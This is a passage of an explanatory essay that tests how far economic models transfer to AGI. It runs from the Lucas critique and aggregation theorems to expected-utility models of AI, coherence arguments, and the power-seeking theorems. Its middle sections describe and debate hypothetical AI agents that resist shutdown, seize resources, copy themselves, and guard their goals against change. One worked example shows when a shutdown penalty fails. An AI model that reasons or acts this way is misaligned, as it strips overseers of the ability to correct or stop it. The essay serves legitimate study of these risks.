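If the refund is permanent, machines cost $90 from now on, and the yearly cost falls by a tenth, from $29 to $26.10. If the refund lasts only one year, the firm pays $90 for a machine that will still be worth $85 next year, when new ones cost $100 again. The first year costs $12.60 in interest and $5 in lost value, or $17.60 in total. The temporary refund saves the firm $11.40 in that year, and the permanent one saves $2.90.

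In Lucas's model, investment responds in proportion to this cost. A forecaster who had measured how firms react to permanent tax changes would therefore underestimate the boost from a one-year refund by a factor of almost four. Lucas calculated a factor of about 4.5 for a credit that is typically unavailable for five years and then available for one, and about 7 for a credit that comes and goes nearly every year.

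The forecaster would at least get the direction right, but in Lucas's inflation example, the effect on output disappears. Sellers who see their own price rise can't tell at once whether all prices are rising, so they produce more when inflation is unexpectedly high. Past data therefore show inflation and output rising together, but a government that kept inflation permanently high would get no extra output once sellers expected it.

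Lucas called the short-term forecasting success of economists' models "unquestioned", but argued that it was no evidence of how well they could predict the effects of a new policy. He was more hopeful about predicting the effects of policies that follow a stable and well-understood rule, because economists can work out what firms would expect under the rule.

### A theory that implies less than people assume

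In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that even if every assumption about individuals is true, including that they all maximise utility, little follows about the market as a whole.

In *Individual Excess Demands*, Chiappori and Ekeland give three properties that define the demand of one rational consumer. The consumer buys the same things if all prices and income double, and spends the whole budget. The third property, the Slutsky conditions, limits how purchases respond to prices. For example, if a good's price rises and the consumer gets just enough extra income to make up for it, the consumer will not buy more of that good.

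The first two properties also hold for the market, but the Slutsky conditions may not. A price change makes some people richer and others poorer, and the two groups may spend differently. If wheat becomes more expensive, wheat farmers have more to spend. If they spend enough of it on bread, total demand for wheat can rise with its price.

Excess demand is the quantity people want to buy minus the quantity they want to sell. *Market Excess Demand Functions* (Sonnenschein, 1972) showed that it can follow any polynomial over some range of prices, even when everyone is rational. For example, it could be −(p − 1)(p − 2)(p − 3), where p is the price relative to other goods. Excess demand is then zero at prices of 1, 2 and 3, so the market has three equilibria.

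Suppose this market starts at a price of 1 and demand increases by 0.38 at every price. The nearest equilibrium moves up to about 1.37. If demand increases by 0.40 instead, the low equilibrium disappears, leaving only one at about 3.16. Comparative statics is unreliable in such a market because a slightly larger change in conditions can have a far larger effect. *Still Dead After All These Years* (1999) raises a similar problem for proposals to redistribute wealth and then leave the outcome to competition. These proposals assume that the market has a single equilibrium and will move to it.

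These theorems describe possible cases, which may be rare in practice. Hardly anyone's income depends on the price of salt, so the demand for salt almost certainly slopes down. Demand is more likely to fail to slope down when the price determines many people's incomes, as wages do. In either case, whether market demand slopes down depends on people's incomes and tastes as well as on rational choice, and incomes and tastes may differ in a new setting.

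### Why past success is not enough

In *Why Look Under the Hood?*, Hausman (1992) argued that checking a theory's assumptions matters most when we extend the theory to new circumstances or when it has already failed. He was criticising Friedman's view that only a theory's predictions matter, and he used the example of buying a used car. Even if the buyer only wants a car that drives safely, economically and comfortably, a test drive covers only a tiny part of how it will perform. A mechanic can add useful information by examining the engine, particularly if the buyer plans to use the car in new conditions.

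A model can have a false assumption and still be useful, just as a broken air conditioner hardly matters in a car driven in Alaska. Hausman also accepted that inspecting a model's assumptions adds less when the model has a long track record. Simon's *Testability and Approximation* (1963) proposed that a model's conclusions will be approximately correct if real conditions are close enough to its assumptions. But it is hard to know what counts as close enough. In the market with three equilibria, a forecaster who mistook an increase of 0.40 for one of 0.38 would predict a price of 1.37 instead of 3.16.

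The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued that before we expect a policy that worked in one place to work in another, we need evidence that it can play the same causal role there and that the other factors it depends on are present. One of her examples is a programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that provided food for young children and nutrition advice for their mothers. Malnutrition fell there, but a similar programme in Bangladesh had little effect. A likely reason is that in many Bangladeshi households the husband did the shopping and the mother-in-law shared out the food, so advising mothers changed little. In the rice experiment, meat in the diet was one of the factors the result depended on, and Gansu mostly lacked it.

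Applying a result to a new setting seems to require knowing so much about that setting that we might not need the result. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel called this problem the extrapolator's circle, and proposed comparing the two systems only at the steps where they are likely to differ. For example, aflatoxin, a poison from mould on food, causes liver cancer in rats at doses that leave mice unharmed. Both species turn the poison into a dangerous form in much the same way, but mice are far better at neutralising it afterwards. Human livers are more like rat livers at that step, so rats are the better guide to human risk. Toxicologists could conclude this without knowing everything about how aflatoxin affects people.

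Steel's method still requires researchers to examine part of the new system. They can't examine a future AGI, so they have to study existing AI systems and judge which features are likely to persist.

A defender of Friedman could reply that he never recommended trusting a theory blindly. On a sympathetic reading, he was a pragmatist who wanted economists to use many kinds of evidence, and *Milton Friedman's Stance* (Hoover, 2004) describes his method as causal realism. In passages that Hausman quotes, Friedman accepted that a theory's success in one area should raise our confidence about another, depending on how closely related we judge the two to be. He also accepted that people must sometimes make this judgement before they can run a satisfactory test.

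A defender of Friedman could add that every model has false assumptions, and that inspecting them doesn't always show which ones matter. Economists had long known that some employers have power over wages, but measurements of employment were what cast doubt on the standard prediction about minimum wages, as Friedman would have wanted. This is a good reply wherever such measurements are possible. For AGI they mostly are not, so even a follower of Friedman has to judge how closely an AGI would resemble the people and firms the model was built on, which is hard to do without examining the assumptions.

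### Questions for a transferred model

Anyone who uses an economic model in a new setting can ask:

1. Which assumption would reverse the conclusion if it were false, and is there evidence for it in the new setting?
2. Does the theory allow exceptions, and does the new setting meet their conditions?
3. Will the agents behave differently once they learn about the change or expect it to last?
4. Does the conclusion follow from the theory alone, or does it also need something extra, such as a single equilibrium?
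5. What else helped to produce the result in the original setting, and is it present in the new one?
6. At which step are the old and new systems most likely to differ, and can anyone observe that step?

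## What follows if AGI is modelled as maximising expected utility?

The most influential economic model of AGI, and one of the simplest, treats it as a single agent that maximises expected utility. Omohundro introduced the model in 2007, borrowing the rational agent that John von Neumann had helped establish as the foundation of microeconomics. One alarming prediction of the model is that an AGI would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, almost regardless of the goal its builders gave it.

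### The chess robot

Steve Omohundro's standard example is a robot that plays chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot's utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. Nothing in that goal concerns people, electricity or the robot's own survival. Yet in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro predicted that such a robot, if sufficiently powerful, would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, unless its designers were very careful.

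Suppose, for example, that the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if someone unplugs it. If resisting has a one in ten chance of success, it is worth 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 expected wins, while doing nothing is worth none. So the robot resists, even though it has no fear of death. Its designers could subtract 150 from its utility whenever it resists, and it would then let them unplug it. But if it later expected to win 2,000 more games, resisting would be worth 200 − 150 = 50, and it would resist despite the penalty.

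The same reasoning applies to resources, since more computing power lets the robot search more moves and win more often. It also applies to the goal itself. If someone changed the robot's goal to winning at draughts, it would win fewer games of chess, so judged by its current goal, the robot has reason to prevent the change. Omohundro called these tendencies drives. The claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue the same means, such as resources and continued operation, is now known as instrumental convergence.

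Omohundro allowed for a few exceptions. An agent might rewrite its own utility function to make a threat believable, for example by coming to value revenge on anyone who harms it. If designers define a chess robot's utility as the number on its internal win counter, instead of the games it wins, the robot can raise the number without playing. So even within the model, the forecast depends on exactly what the utility function refers to.

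### Why an AGI might fit the model

Omohundro expected AGI to fit this model because an agent of any other kind can be made to waste its resources. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a fee of 1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and 100 in cash. It pays 1 to swap A for C, 1 to swap C for B, and 1 to swap B for A. It now has A again, but only 97 in cash. Each cycle of this money pump costs it 3, so after 33 cycles it has 1 left.

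An agent with circular preferences can lose out even if nobody is trying to exploit it. Omohundro described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles without ending up better off. He thought competitors and natural selection would remove only the weaknesses that somebody was already exploiting, but that a self-improving AI could examine its own design and remove the others too, as long as this did not take too many resources.

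Circular preferences break only one of the conditions for maximising expected utility. In the 1940s, von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four. Two of them, completeness and transitivity, are familiar from the first section: the agent can compare any two options, if only to be indifferent between them, and its rankings don't conflict like the circular ones above. The other two are:

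- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the other 50% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other probability above zero.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of C is small enough, but not if that chance is large enough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has used a money pump to show how an agent that violates the independence axiom can lose money. Many people would choose a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million, but would choose a 45% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose an agent with these preferences gets a prize only if a coin lands heads, and a switch determines whether the prize is $1 million or the 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts at $1 million. Before the toss, the agent is choosing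 between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, so it pays a penny to move the switch to the gamble. If the coin lands heads, it now prefers the certain $1 million and pays another penny to move the switch back. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent has less money than if it had left the switch alone.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out the whole argument so that readers can check each premise:

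1. An agent that breaks any of the four conditions will accept some series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss.
2. An AGI will not be exploitable in this way, because its builders will put a great deal of work into making it competent.
3. Knowing that an AGI acts as if it maximises expected utility helps us to predict what it will do.

The first two premises, together with the theorem, imply that an AGI will act as if it maximises expected utility. The third premise makes that conclusion useful. The philosopher Adam Bales rejects all three.

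### Preferences that avoid a sure loss

Nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest thing Bales could find involves an agent so averse to some outcome that it will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of it, a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk and so on, however small the risk becomes. Each penny buys the agent a lower risk, so it has no sure loss. Bales suggests that we could assume continuity because it keeps the model simple. Continuity would then be an ordinary idealisation, like treating sacks of salt as identical, rather than a condition that any competent AGI must meet.

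An agent that violates independence can also escape the money pump by sticking to its plan after it moves the switch. It then pays only one penny and gets the gamble it wanted. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant goes further, arguing that agents that choose a whole plan in advance have no reason to satisfy independence.

The dispute about completeness has been fiercer. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not mention exploitation. Money-pump arguments link the two, but they need assumptions of their own. Thornley's example of incomplete preferences is a person choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. The person prefers neither, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't make them prefer it. Someone who was indifferent between the two would take the egg once it came with a dollar.

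Such a person can lose money, but their preferences don't force them to. If they hold the egg and the dollar, they may swap them for the album, since they don't prefer what they have to the album. They don't prefer the album to the egg alone either, so they may then swap again and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley suggests a rule that prevents this, which is never to accept anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Someone who has given up the egg and the dollar would then refuse the egg alone. Thornley shows that an agent can follow this rule without ever acting against a preference if it can foresee the offers and its definite preferences are transitive, and that no money pump for completeness works on an agent that does so.

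One reader replied to the essay that the theorems are real and relevant, and that Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness. Bales suspects that a money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model an AGI's behaviour, rather than how it really decides, but leaves the question open. Thornley's rule shows that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid a sure loss, but not whether anyone will build an AGI with such preferences. Thornley has since proposed doing so deliberately. Unlike the chess robot, an AI with no preference between shutting down earlier and shutting down later would not give up anything to prevent a shutdown.

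In 2019 the researcher John Wentworth described a class of agents that have incomplete preferences and work like committees. For example, a system might have one part that ranks designs only by speed and another that ranks them only by safety, and change its design only if neither part ranks the new one lower.

| Design | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 | 2 |
| Safe | 2 | 5 |
| Faster | 6 | 2 |

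The system refuses to swap Fast for Safe or Safe for Fast. A single utility function could explain this only by giving both designs the same utility. But the system would swap Fast for Faster, so Faster must have a higher utility than Fast, and therefore than Safe. The system should then swap Safe for Faster, but the part that cares about safety vetoes this, so no single utility function fits. Still, nobody can pump money out of the system if both parts also value money, because every change it accepts makes at least one part better off and neither worse off. Wentworth's own example was a financial market, in which each trader may be rational although the market as a whole doesn't behave like one rational trader.

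But a committee like this misses opportunities. Suppose one of two equally likely offers will arrive tomorrow. One would add 5 to speed and take 1 from safety, and the other would do the reverse. The committee would veto either. If its parts agree today to accept whichever offer comes, each can expect to gain 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2. In 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell argued that such agreements would push a committee towards acting as if it had one utility function. This requires the parts to foresee the offers and keep to the deal. Human committees often can't, but it might be easier for the parts of one AI system.

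### Would an AGI remove every weakness?

Even where breaking a condition allows a sure loss, an AGI may not bother to satisfy it. Bales notes that companies face fierce competition, yet many company boards decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the board has the circular preferences of the money pump. Boards presumably still vote because hardly anyone can exploit this or because voting has other advantages. This fits Alchian's point that a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals.

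The benefits of perfect consistency may be small for an AGI as well. An inconsistency in its preferences harms it only if somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it, and has the right things to trade. Consistent preferences also don't protect it against most of the ways people actually take advantage of each other. For example, a fraudster can cheat a perfect maximiser of expected utility by giving it false information. An AGI's builders might do better to focus on teaching it to recognise fraud.

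Consistency also takes a lot of computation. An agent tracking 50 yes-or-no facts about the world has 2⁵⁰ possible combinations to consider, which is more than a thousand trillion. Naudé (2023) concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* that expected utility theory suits AI only in narrow applications, or "small worlds". If he is right, the theory is a poor fit for AGI. Bales is less pessimistic, because an agent can describe the world in less detail or use shortcuts that come close to the best choice.

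Omohundro expected self-improvement to overcome such obstacles, but Bales describes a case in which it wouldn't. An AGI with the circular preferences above is designing its successor. A consistent successor would have to lack at least one of those preferences, and might prefer A to C. It would then sometimes pay to get A instead of C, which the original AGI, preferring C to A, would see as paying to make things worse. So an inconsistent agent doesn't always have a reason to build a consistent one.

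It isn't clear that greater intelligence brings greater consistency. Humans break the conditions for maximising expected utility in several ways, whereas researchers have found that many other animals come close to satisfying them, possibly because a mind that notices more differences between situations has more preferences to keep consistent.

Bales therefore defends a weaker claim, that making an AGI competent will probably push it some way towards maximising expected utility, particularly in situations it often faces or where others try to exploit it. How far it will be pushed is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to measure this in language models.

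### Any behaviour maximises something

Even if we knew that an AGI would maximise expected utility, we couldn't predict anything it would do without knowing its utility function. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows this with a simple construction. For any agent, we can write down what it would do in every possible situation, then define a utility function that gives 1 point each time the agent does what is written down and 0 points otherwise. Over 100 steps the agent scores 100 and anything that acts differently scores less, so the agent maximises this function. The construction works equally well for a chess champion and a robot that only twitches.

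Even the money pump can be explained this way. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent appears to have circular preferences, but it may have wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three, in which case each trade was worth a penny to it.

Economists avoid this problem by making assumptions about what people want. The salt buyers in the first section care about salt and money, and they value a dollar the same on Monday and Tuesday. Without such assumptions, no purchase could count as irrational. Anyone who applies the model to AGI also has to say what sort of things an AGI will care about. Omohundro did so at the start, by defining an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal in the world. Rohin Shah objects to people who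 thought they could derive the goal from the theorem.

Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, accepted that Shah's argument was technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between consistent preferences and goals. Katja Grace tried to explain that connection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She agreed that a consistent agent could behave in any way, but argued that some behaviour becomes more likely as agents become more consistent.

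Grace's example is a software assistant that agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes at $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. An observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if the assistant has real internal preferences for money and for a better membership, and weighs them differently in each comparison, then both it and its makers have a reason to change it. The result will probably be a less wasteful version of the same assistant, better at getting memberships cheaply, and is very unlikely to be an agent that wants to twitch.

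The coherence argument seems right for systems that have something like internal preferences, but it gives little indication of how strong the pressure towards consistency is. Grace points out that humans still make inconsistent choices between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise finds that systems face some pressure towards consistency but won't necessarily become consistent.

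Others have replied that training removes strange preferences. Developers usually score an AI by the results it achieves, and one that trades in circles gets a low score. This is a good reason to expect AGI to care about results, but it depends on how developers train AI, not on the theorem. Shah does not object to this kind of argument, and also thinks that people are likely to build AI systems with goals.

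### Counting goals

Even if we don't know an AGI's goal, we can ask what most goals have in common. Suppose an agent faces two doors. The first leads to one end state, X. The second lets the agent choose between two others, Y and Z. The agent stays permanently in the end state it reaches, and cares only about which one that is.

Suppose we assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to the end states X, Y and Z at random. X gets the highest value in two of the six possible assignments, and Y or Z gets it in the other four. An agent that always acts optimally therefore takes the second door, which leads to Y or Z, in two thirds of cases, although nobody gave it a preference for keeping its options open. If X means being switched off, and Y and Z are things the agent could do while running, then staying on is optimal for two thirds of these random goals.

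The fraction depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row in the table below differs from the original case in one way, and the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Change to the original case | Agents that take the second door |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| The second door leads to 99 end states | 99% |
| The agent follows its best plan 80% of the time and otherwise picks a door at random | 63% |
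| Y and Z take nine steps longer to reach, and each step of delay reduces their value by 1% | 61% |
| The same delay, with a 10% reduction per step | 26% |
| The agent cares about its exact sequence of actions, and each door allows equally many sequences | 50% |
| Training makes X the agent's favourite nine times out of ten, and the other goals are random | 7% |

The row with 99 end states shows why the argument worries people, since a running AGI might be able to do millions of things and one that has been switched off can do only one. An impatient agent may still prefer to be switched off if that end state comes sooner. The row about sequences of actions returns to Shah's twitching robot. If goals can be about any series of movements, most of them give the agent no reason to keep its options open.

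*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a 2021 paper by Alex Turner and co-authors, proves a general version of this result. It uses a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward in each. It defines the power of a state, roughly, as the reward that an optimal agent could get from there, averaged over many possible goals. In the original door example, the average value is 1/2 behind the first door and 2/3 behind the second, because behind the second the agent can take the better of two outcomes.

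The theorem applies when one action leads to a copy of everything another action leads to, plus more. Whatever set of rewards we start with, if we shuffle which state gets which reward in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the action with more options as favour the other. A related result, which counts end states as the door example does, holds for agents that care about the distant future as much as the present. The proof counts every shuffled version equally.

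This makes instrumental convergence robust in one respect, since it holds for many environments and goals. But two of its assumptions are doubtful for AGI. One is that the agent acts optimally, which no system does in a complicated world. This assumption may not be critical, because Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in a 2022 paper that similar tendencies appear in many agents that aren't optimal, provided that changing an agent's goal reliably changes what it brings about. The third row of the table is a simple case.

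The assumption that goals are evenly spread is harder to defend, because developers don't pick goals at random. They train a system towards particular behaviour, and if the training makes it favour X, it doesn't matter that most goals favour Y or Z. Changing only this assumption reverses the prediction, as the last row of the table shows. Training might fail, and a developer who can't tell which goal a system has learned can't rule out the other goals, but the theorem can't be used to estimate how often training fails.

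Turner came to share these doubts. In 2022 he argued that reward is not usually what a trained system aims for. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and these need not include any attempt to get more reward. A theorem about agents that maximise reward may therefore be little help in predicting how trained systems behave. Turner still considered the mathematics correct, but said he had imagined retracting the paper so that it would stop misleading people about such systems.

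### What long tasks select for

The researcher Jessica Taylor gives a separate argument for expecting AGI to plan around consequences, based on which kinds of system do well on hard tasks rather than on money pumps or random goals. Repairing a sink takes planning, unlike multiplying large numbers, because success depends on whether the sink works afterwards. Even someone proving a theorem has to consider which lines of thought are likely to be productive. A good problem-solver has to look further ahead as tasks get longer and more complicated.

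Suppose a system can produce 1 unit a day with the machine it has, or spend ten days acquiring a second machine and then produce 2 units a day.

| Length of task | Output without second machine | Output with second machine |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 5 | 0 |
| 20 days | 20 | 20 |
| 100 days | 100 | 180 |

Developers who keep whichever system produces the most will end up with one that acquires resources if they test systems on 100-day tasks, but not on 5-day tasks. They don't need to want this or even know about it. The argument resembles Alchian's account of firms and has the same conditions. Some of the systems must try acquiring a second machine, and the tests must be long enough for that machine to increase total output.

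Taylor's argument assumes much less than Omohundro's. The system doesn't need complete preferences or one utility function for everything. It only has to weigh consequences within the part of the world its task involves. The argument also explains why the danger might grow as companies give AI longer tasks. Its weakness is that being good at planning doesn't imply wanting anything beyond the task. Taylor is more tentative about that step, and notes that current training methods fit a system closely to the problems it practises on, which may leave less room for wider goals.

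Shah makes a similar point about Google Maps, which plans routes very well but never tries to acquire more computers. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, replied that Google Maps plans only within a model of the world that people gave it. A general system builds its own model, and a good enough model will include the fact that resources and continued operation are useful. An AGI could discover the drives that Omohundro predicted in this way, but whether it acts on them still depends on its goal. In the example of the machines, a system that values only its output over the 100 days has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off on day 20, but no reason to keep running on day 101.

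## Does the expected-utility model make predictions that can be tested?

Friedman judged a model by whether its predictions come true, and nobody can yet test a model of AGI that way. But if expected-utility theory describes intelligent behaviour in general, it should also yield predictions about people, animals or companies that we can check today. In September 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Eliezer Yudkowsky for examples of such predictions in a written debate, and other researchers took up the question after reading the transcript.

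### Predictions that everybody already makes

Ngo asked whether economists' successful predictions are good evidence for expected-utility theory. Yudkowsky thought the Moon landings were better evidence, because brains that evolved for life on the savanna later worked out how to reach the Moon. He used "utility" to mean whatever lets a mind weigh possible outcomes by value and likelihood and steer towards the better ones, and he saw economics as only one place to find it.

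Ngo wanted predictions made in advance. Yudkowsky replied that there are few, because people had already made the theory's deep predictions by shallower reasoning. He compared it with evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans will enjoy sex. Evolution explains why humans get that enjoyment from sex rather than from rolling down hills, even though the prediction sounds too obvious to count. His example for expected utility was that if a new regulation blocks one way of making money, a person who wants money will look for another.

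Ngo objected that people easily overestimate how well a theory fits facts they already know, and that advance predictions are almost the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky answered that we know of only two general problem-solving processes, natural selection and human thought, and that anyone who refuses to draw conclusions from them will end up relying on some other, unstated theory. Ngo thought that having only two cases made it more troubling that a theory of intelligence had not successfully predicted anything new about either.

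Economics offers the theory less support than Ngo's question suggests. People buy less of a good when its price rises, but so did Becker's random shoppers, who had budgets but no preferences. Yudkowsky's regulation example is stronger evidence, because a random chooser would not look for a new source of income. But Wentworth's committee, which has no single utility function, would look for new income if both its parts valued money. The example is therefore evidence that people pursue goals resourcefully, but not that they maximise expected utility.

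Ngo also asked for forecasts about the near future. Yudkowsky said he expected AGI to kill everyone before anyone commercialised self-driving cars. Two months later, he said only that this would not surprise him. He also said he would not be surprised by online companions that could hold impressively humanlike conversations. Driverless taxis and chatbot companions both now have paying customers, but neither is much evidence for or against the expected-utility model, because the theory doesn't specify when anyone will build AGI or what companies will sell first.

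### Crisp theory or evocative metaphor

In later comments, Ngo said he worried more that the theory was too vague to be false than that it was false. In the first section's choice between $36 and a lottery ticket, we know the options, the outcomes and the probabilities, so the theory gives a definite answer. To apply it to the behavior of a person or an AGI, somebody first has to decide what counts as an outcome.

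Ngo said that asking him how expected-utility theory is wrong about AI was like asking how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy. Fluid dynamics isn't a theory of markets, even though money flows and markets can be turbulent. He called such ideas evocative metaphors, in contrast to crisp abstractions, which are defined well enough to make robust predictions. He admitted that the comparison was exaggerated, because he thought there was something important in the idea of acting for the sake of consequences. He wanted advance predictions, as people do when they ask each other to bet, because almost any result can fit a metaphor afterwards but it is hard to bet on a metaphor beforehand.

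In the debate, Ngo gave the example of an agent whose sense of honour makes it turn down money. Yudkowsky suggested that an observer might see honour as helping the agent towards some destination. Ngo replied that people don't usually think of moral rules, such as the rule against killing, as means to an end. Yudkowsky attributed this to people's limited insight into their own minds. He may be right, but if both taking money and refusing it can count as pursuing a goal, we need an independent way to find out what the goal is. The same difficulty arose with Shah's twitching robot in the previous section.

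Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was judging a piece of mathematics by the standards of an empirical theory. Newton's theory of gravity led to the discovery of Neptune, he argued, but calculus on its own never predicted a planet. The useful question for Newton was whether planets really move in the way he used calculus to describe, not whether calculus was impressive. Likewise, Yudkowsky thought Ngo should ask how we know that a real system will end up close to the abstraction. Ngo agreed about calculus, but said that its use in mechanics was so clearly defined that it left little room for confusion.

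One reader wondered whether the successes of reinforcement learning were the evidence Ngo was looking for, since the method is a direct engineering application of expected utility. But these successes show only that systems perform well after developers train them to score highly. As Turner argued, a system trained this way isn't necessarily trying to get a high score.

Another reader thought critics should have to name a specific difference between AGI and the theory's agents and show that it undermines the conclusion. Ngo rejected this burden of proof because, he said, it would also require us to accept deep theories that link AGI to capitalism or to symbolic logic until somebody refuted them.

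### A test on bacteria

John Wentworth offered a prediction that biologists could test, and said he had not seen any results on it. A bacterium needs metabolites such as energy carriers, amino acids and membrane lipids. It can often turn one into another and back again by different reactions, which helps when one is plentiful and the other is scarce.

Suppose one reaction uses a unit of energy to turn A into B, and another turns B back into A without recovering the energy. A cell that ran both would use up energy without changing how much A or B it had. Wentworth predicted that the cell would suppress one reaction or the other, depending on which substance is more abundant.

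Utility theory extends this to any number of reactions. Wentworth predicted that, at any given time, we can assign each metabolite a value, much like a price, so that the cell suppresses every reaction whose inputs are worth more than its outputs. In the table below, a unit of energy has a value of 1.

| Conditions | Price of A | Price of B | A + energy → B | B → A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is scarce | 3 | 5 | 4 in, 5 out: runs | 5 in, 3 out: suppressed |
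| B is plentiful | 3 | 2 | 4 in, 2 out: suppressed | 2 in, 3 out: runs |

No set of values for A and B fits a cell that runs both reactions at once, because the first reaction requires B to be worth at least 1 more than A and the second requires B to be worth no more than A. Such a cell loses energy the way an agent caught in a money pump loses money.

To test the prediction on a real bacterium, researchers could:

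1. Measure which reactions are running in particular conditions.
2. Leave out reactions that happen without a catalyst, because cells have little power to stop them.
3. For each remaining reaction, write down that its outputs are worth at least as much as its inputs.
4. Check whether any set of positive prices satisfies all these conditions together.

Such prices exist exactly when no combination of the running reactions uses something up without producing anything. So the test can detect waste that nobody would notice by looking at the reactions in a long chain one at a time.

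The test so far involves no uncertainty. Probabilities matter when an organism stores something for later, such as fat. Suppose a unit of fat will be worth 1 if food is plentiful and 6 if it is scarce, and the organism treats it as worth 2.5 now. This fits a 30% chance of scarcity, since 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.5. The values the organism places on its other stores should then imply the same 30%. If one of them implied 90%, no single set of probabilities would explain the organism's behaviour. Wentworth described this part of the prediction as less developed.

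He expected some exceptions. In signalling networks, for example, cells sometimes burn energy to hold a concentration steady or to respond quickly, and prices for metabolites leave out the value of information. He therefore added a fallback prediction that when a cell seems to waste resources, closer study will usually show that it gets something useful that biologists had not understood.

Adam Shimi, who studies the methods of AI alignment research, objected that this sounded as if the theory would survive even if its prediction failed, and asked what could count against it. Wentworth replied that the fallback can fail too. If biologists investigate an anomaly and find nothing new, that counts heavily against expected-utility theory. Shimi accepted this as a good account of why some failures aren't worrying at first.

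Astronomers have used fallbacks of this kind with mixed results. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, they looked for an unknown planet and found Neptune in 1846. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, and some astronomers proposed another planet close to the Sun, which they named Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein eventually explained Mercury's orbit with a different theory of gravity.

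Wentworth's theory can still be falsified, but less easily than Newton's. Astronomers could use Newton's theory to work out roughly where to look for Neptune, whereas "something useful" is so broad that an imaginative biologist can nearly always suggest a benefit. A stricter test would be to name the benefit in advance, disable the wasteful reaction, and see whether the cell does worse in conditions where the benefit should matter.

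Even a clear success would be limited evidence about AGI. Natural selection has had billions of years to remove waste from bacteria, and Alchian's argument leads us to expect efficient survivors. Wentworth himself distinguished between having consistent values and acting to bring about consequences. A system can have consistent values without aiming at anything, and a system with plenty of resources can achieve the outcome it aims at despite being inconsistent. The forecast that an AGI would resist being switched off depends on the AGI aiming at outcomes, which the bacteria test does not examine. Ngo nevertheless found the example very useful and wanted more like it.

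### A correct argument about the wrong subject

A forecast can also fail even if the theory behind it is sound. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that AI capabilities would grow very fast through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design, uses the improved design to find further improvements, and so on. But deep learning came first. Developers trained large neural networks on a great deal of data, and this produced powerful systems that didn't need to redesign themselves.

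Ngo took this as a warning that even powerful abstractions become messier when applied to the real world. Yudkowsky thought instead that his argument about self-improvement was not wrong, but was about something that turned out not to matter yet. His mistake, he thought, was to concentrate on an interesting route to powerful AI and miss a more boring one, which was to use thousands of chips. He compared this to a company that worries about running its app for a million users and then fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build the app.

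Ngo replied that the forecast had a hidden premise that nothing else would break the abstraction or make it much less relevant. If that premise is false, the whole argument is wrong, even if the reasoning about self-improvement is right. Yudkowsky agreed and added that people should learn to state such premises explicitly.

Economists state this premise when they say "other things equal". An official could be right that the salt tax reduces sales and still see sales rise if a factory that needs a lot of salt opened in the same month.

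Ngo applied the same point to forecasts that AGI will cause human extinction because it pursues goals so effectively. These forecasts also assume that nothing else will intervene, and another surprise as large as deep learning would make that assumption harder to believe, even if we can't predict what the surprise will be. Yudkowsky accepted that there might be another surprise, but he likened counting on a helpful one to expecting to win the lottery because the first ball matched. He put the chance that such a surprise would save humanity below 10%, largely because people seemed so unprepared to take advantage of one.

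The two positions are compatible. Suppose we are 90% sure that a forecast will come true if nothing intervenes, and think there is a 50% chance that nothing will. The forecast then has a 45% chance of coming true with nothing intervening, plus the chance that something intervenes and it comes true anyway. Ngo was right that possible surprises should reduce our confidence in a particular story, but as Yudkowsky argued, they don't make a good outcome likely, because a surprise can also make things worse.

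Self-improvement may still matter. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, reported in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI was writing much of the company's code and substantially speeding up work on its next models. He thought one generation of AI might be building the next on its own within a year or two.

### How far can an imprecise theory reach?

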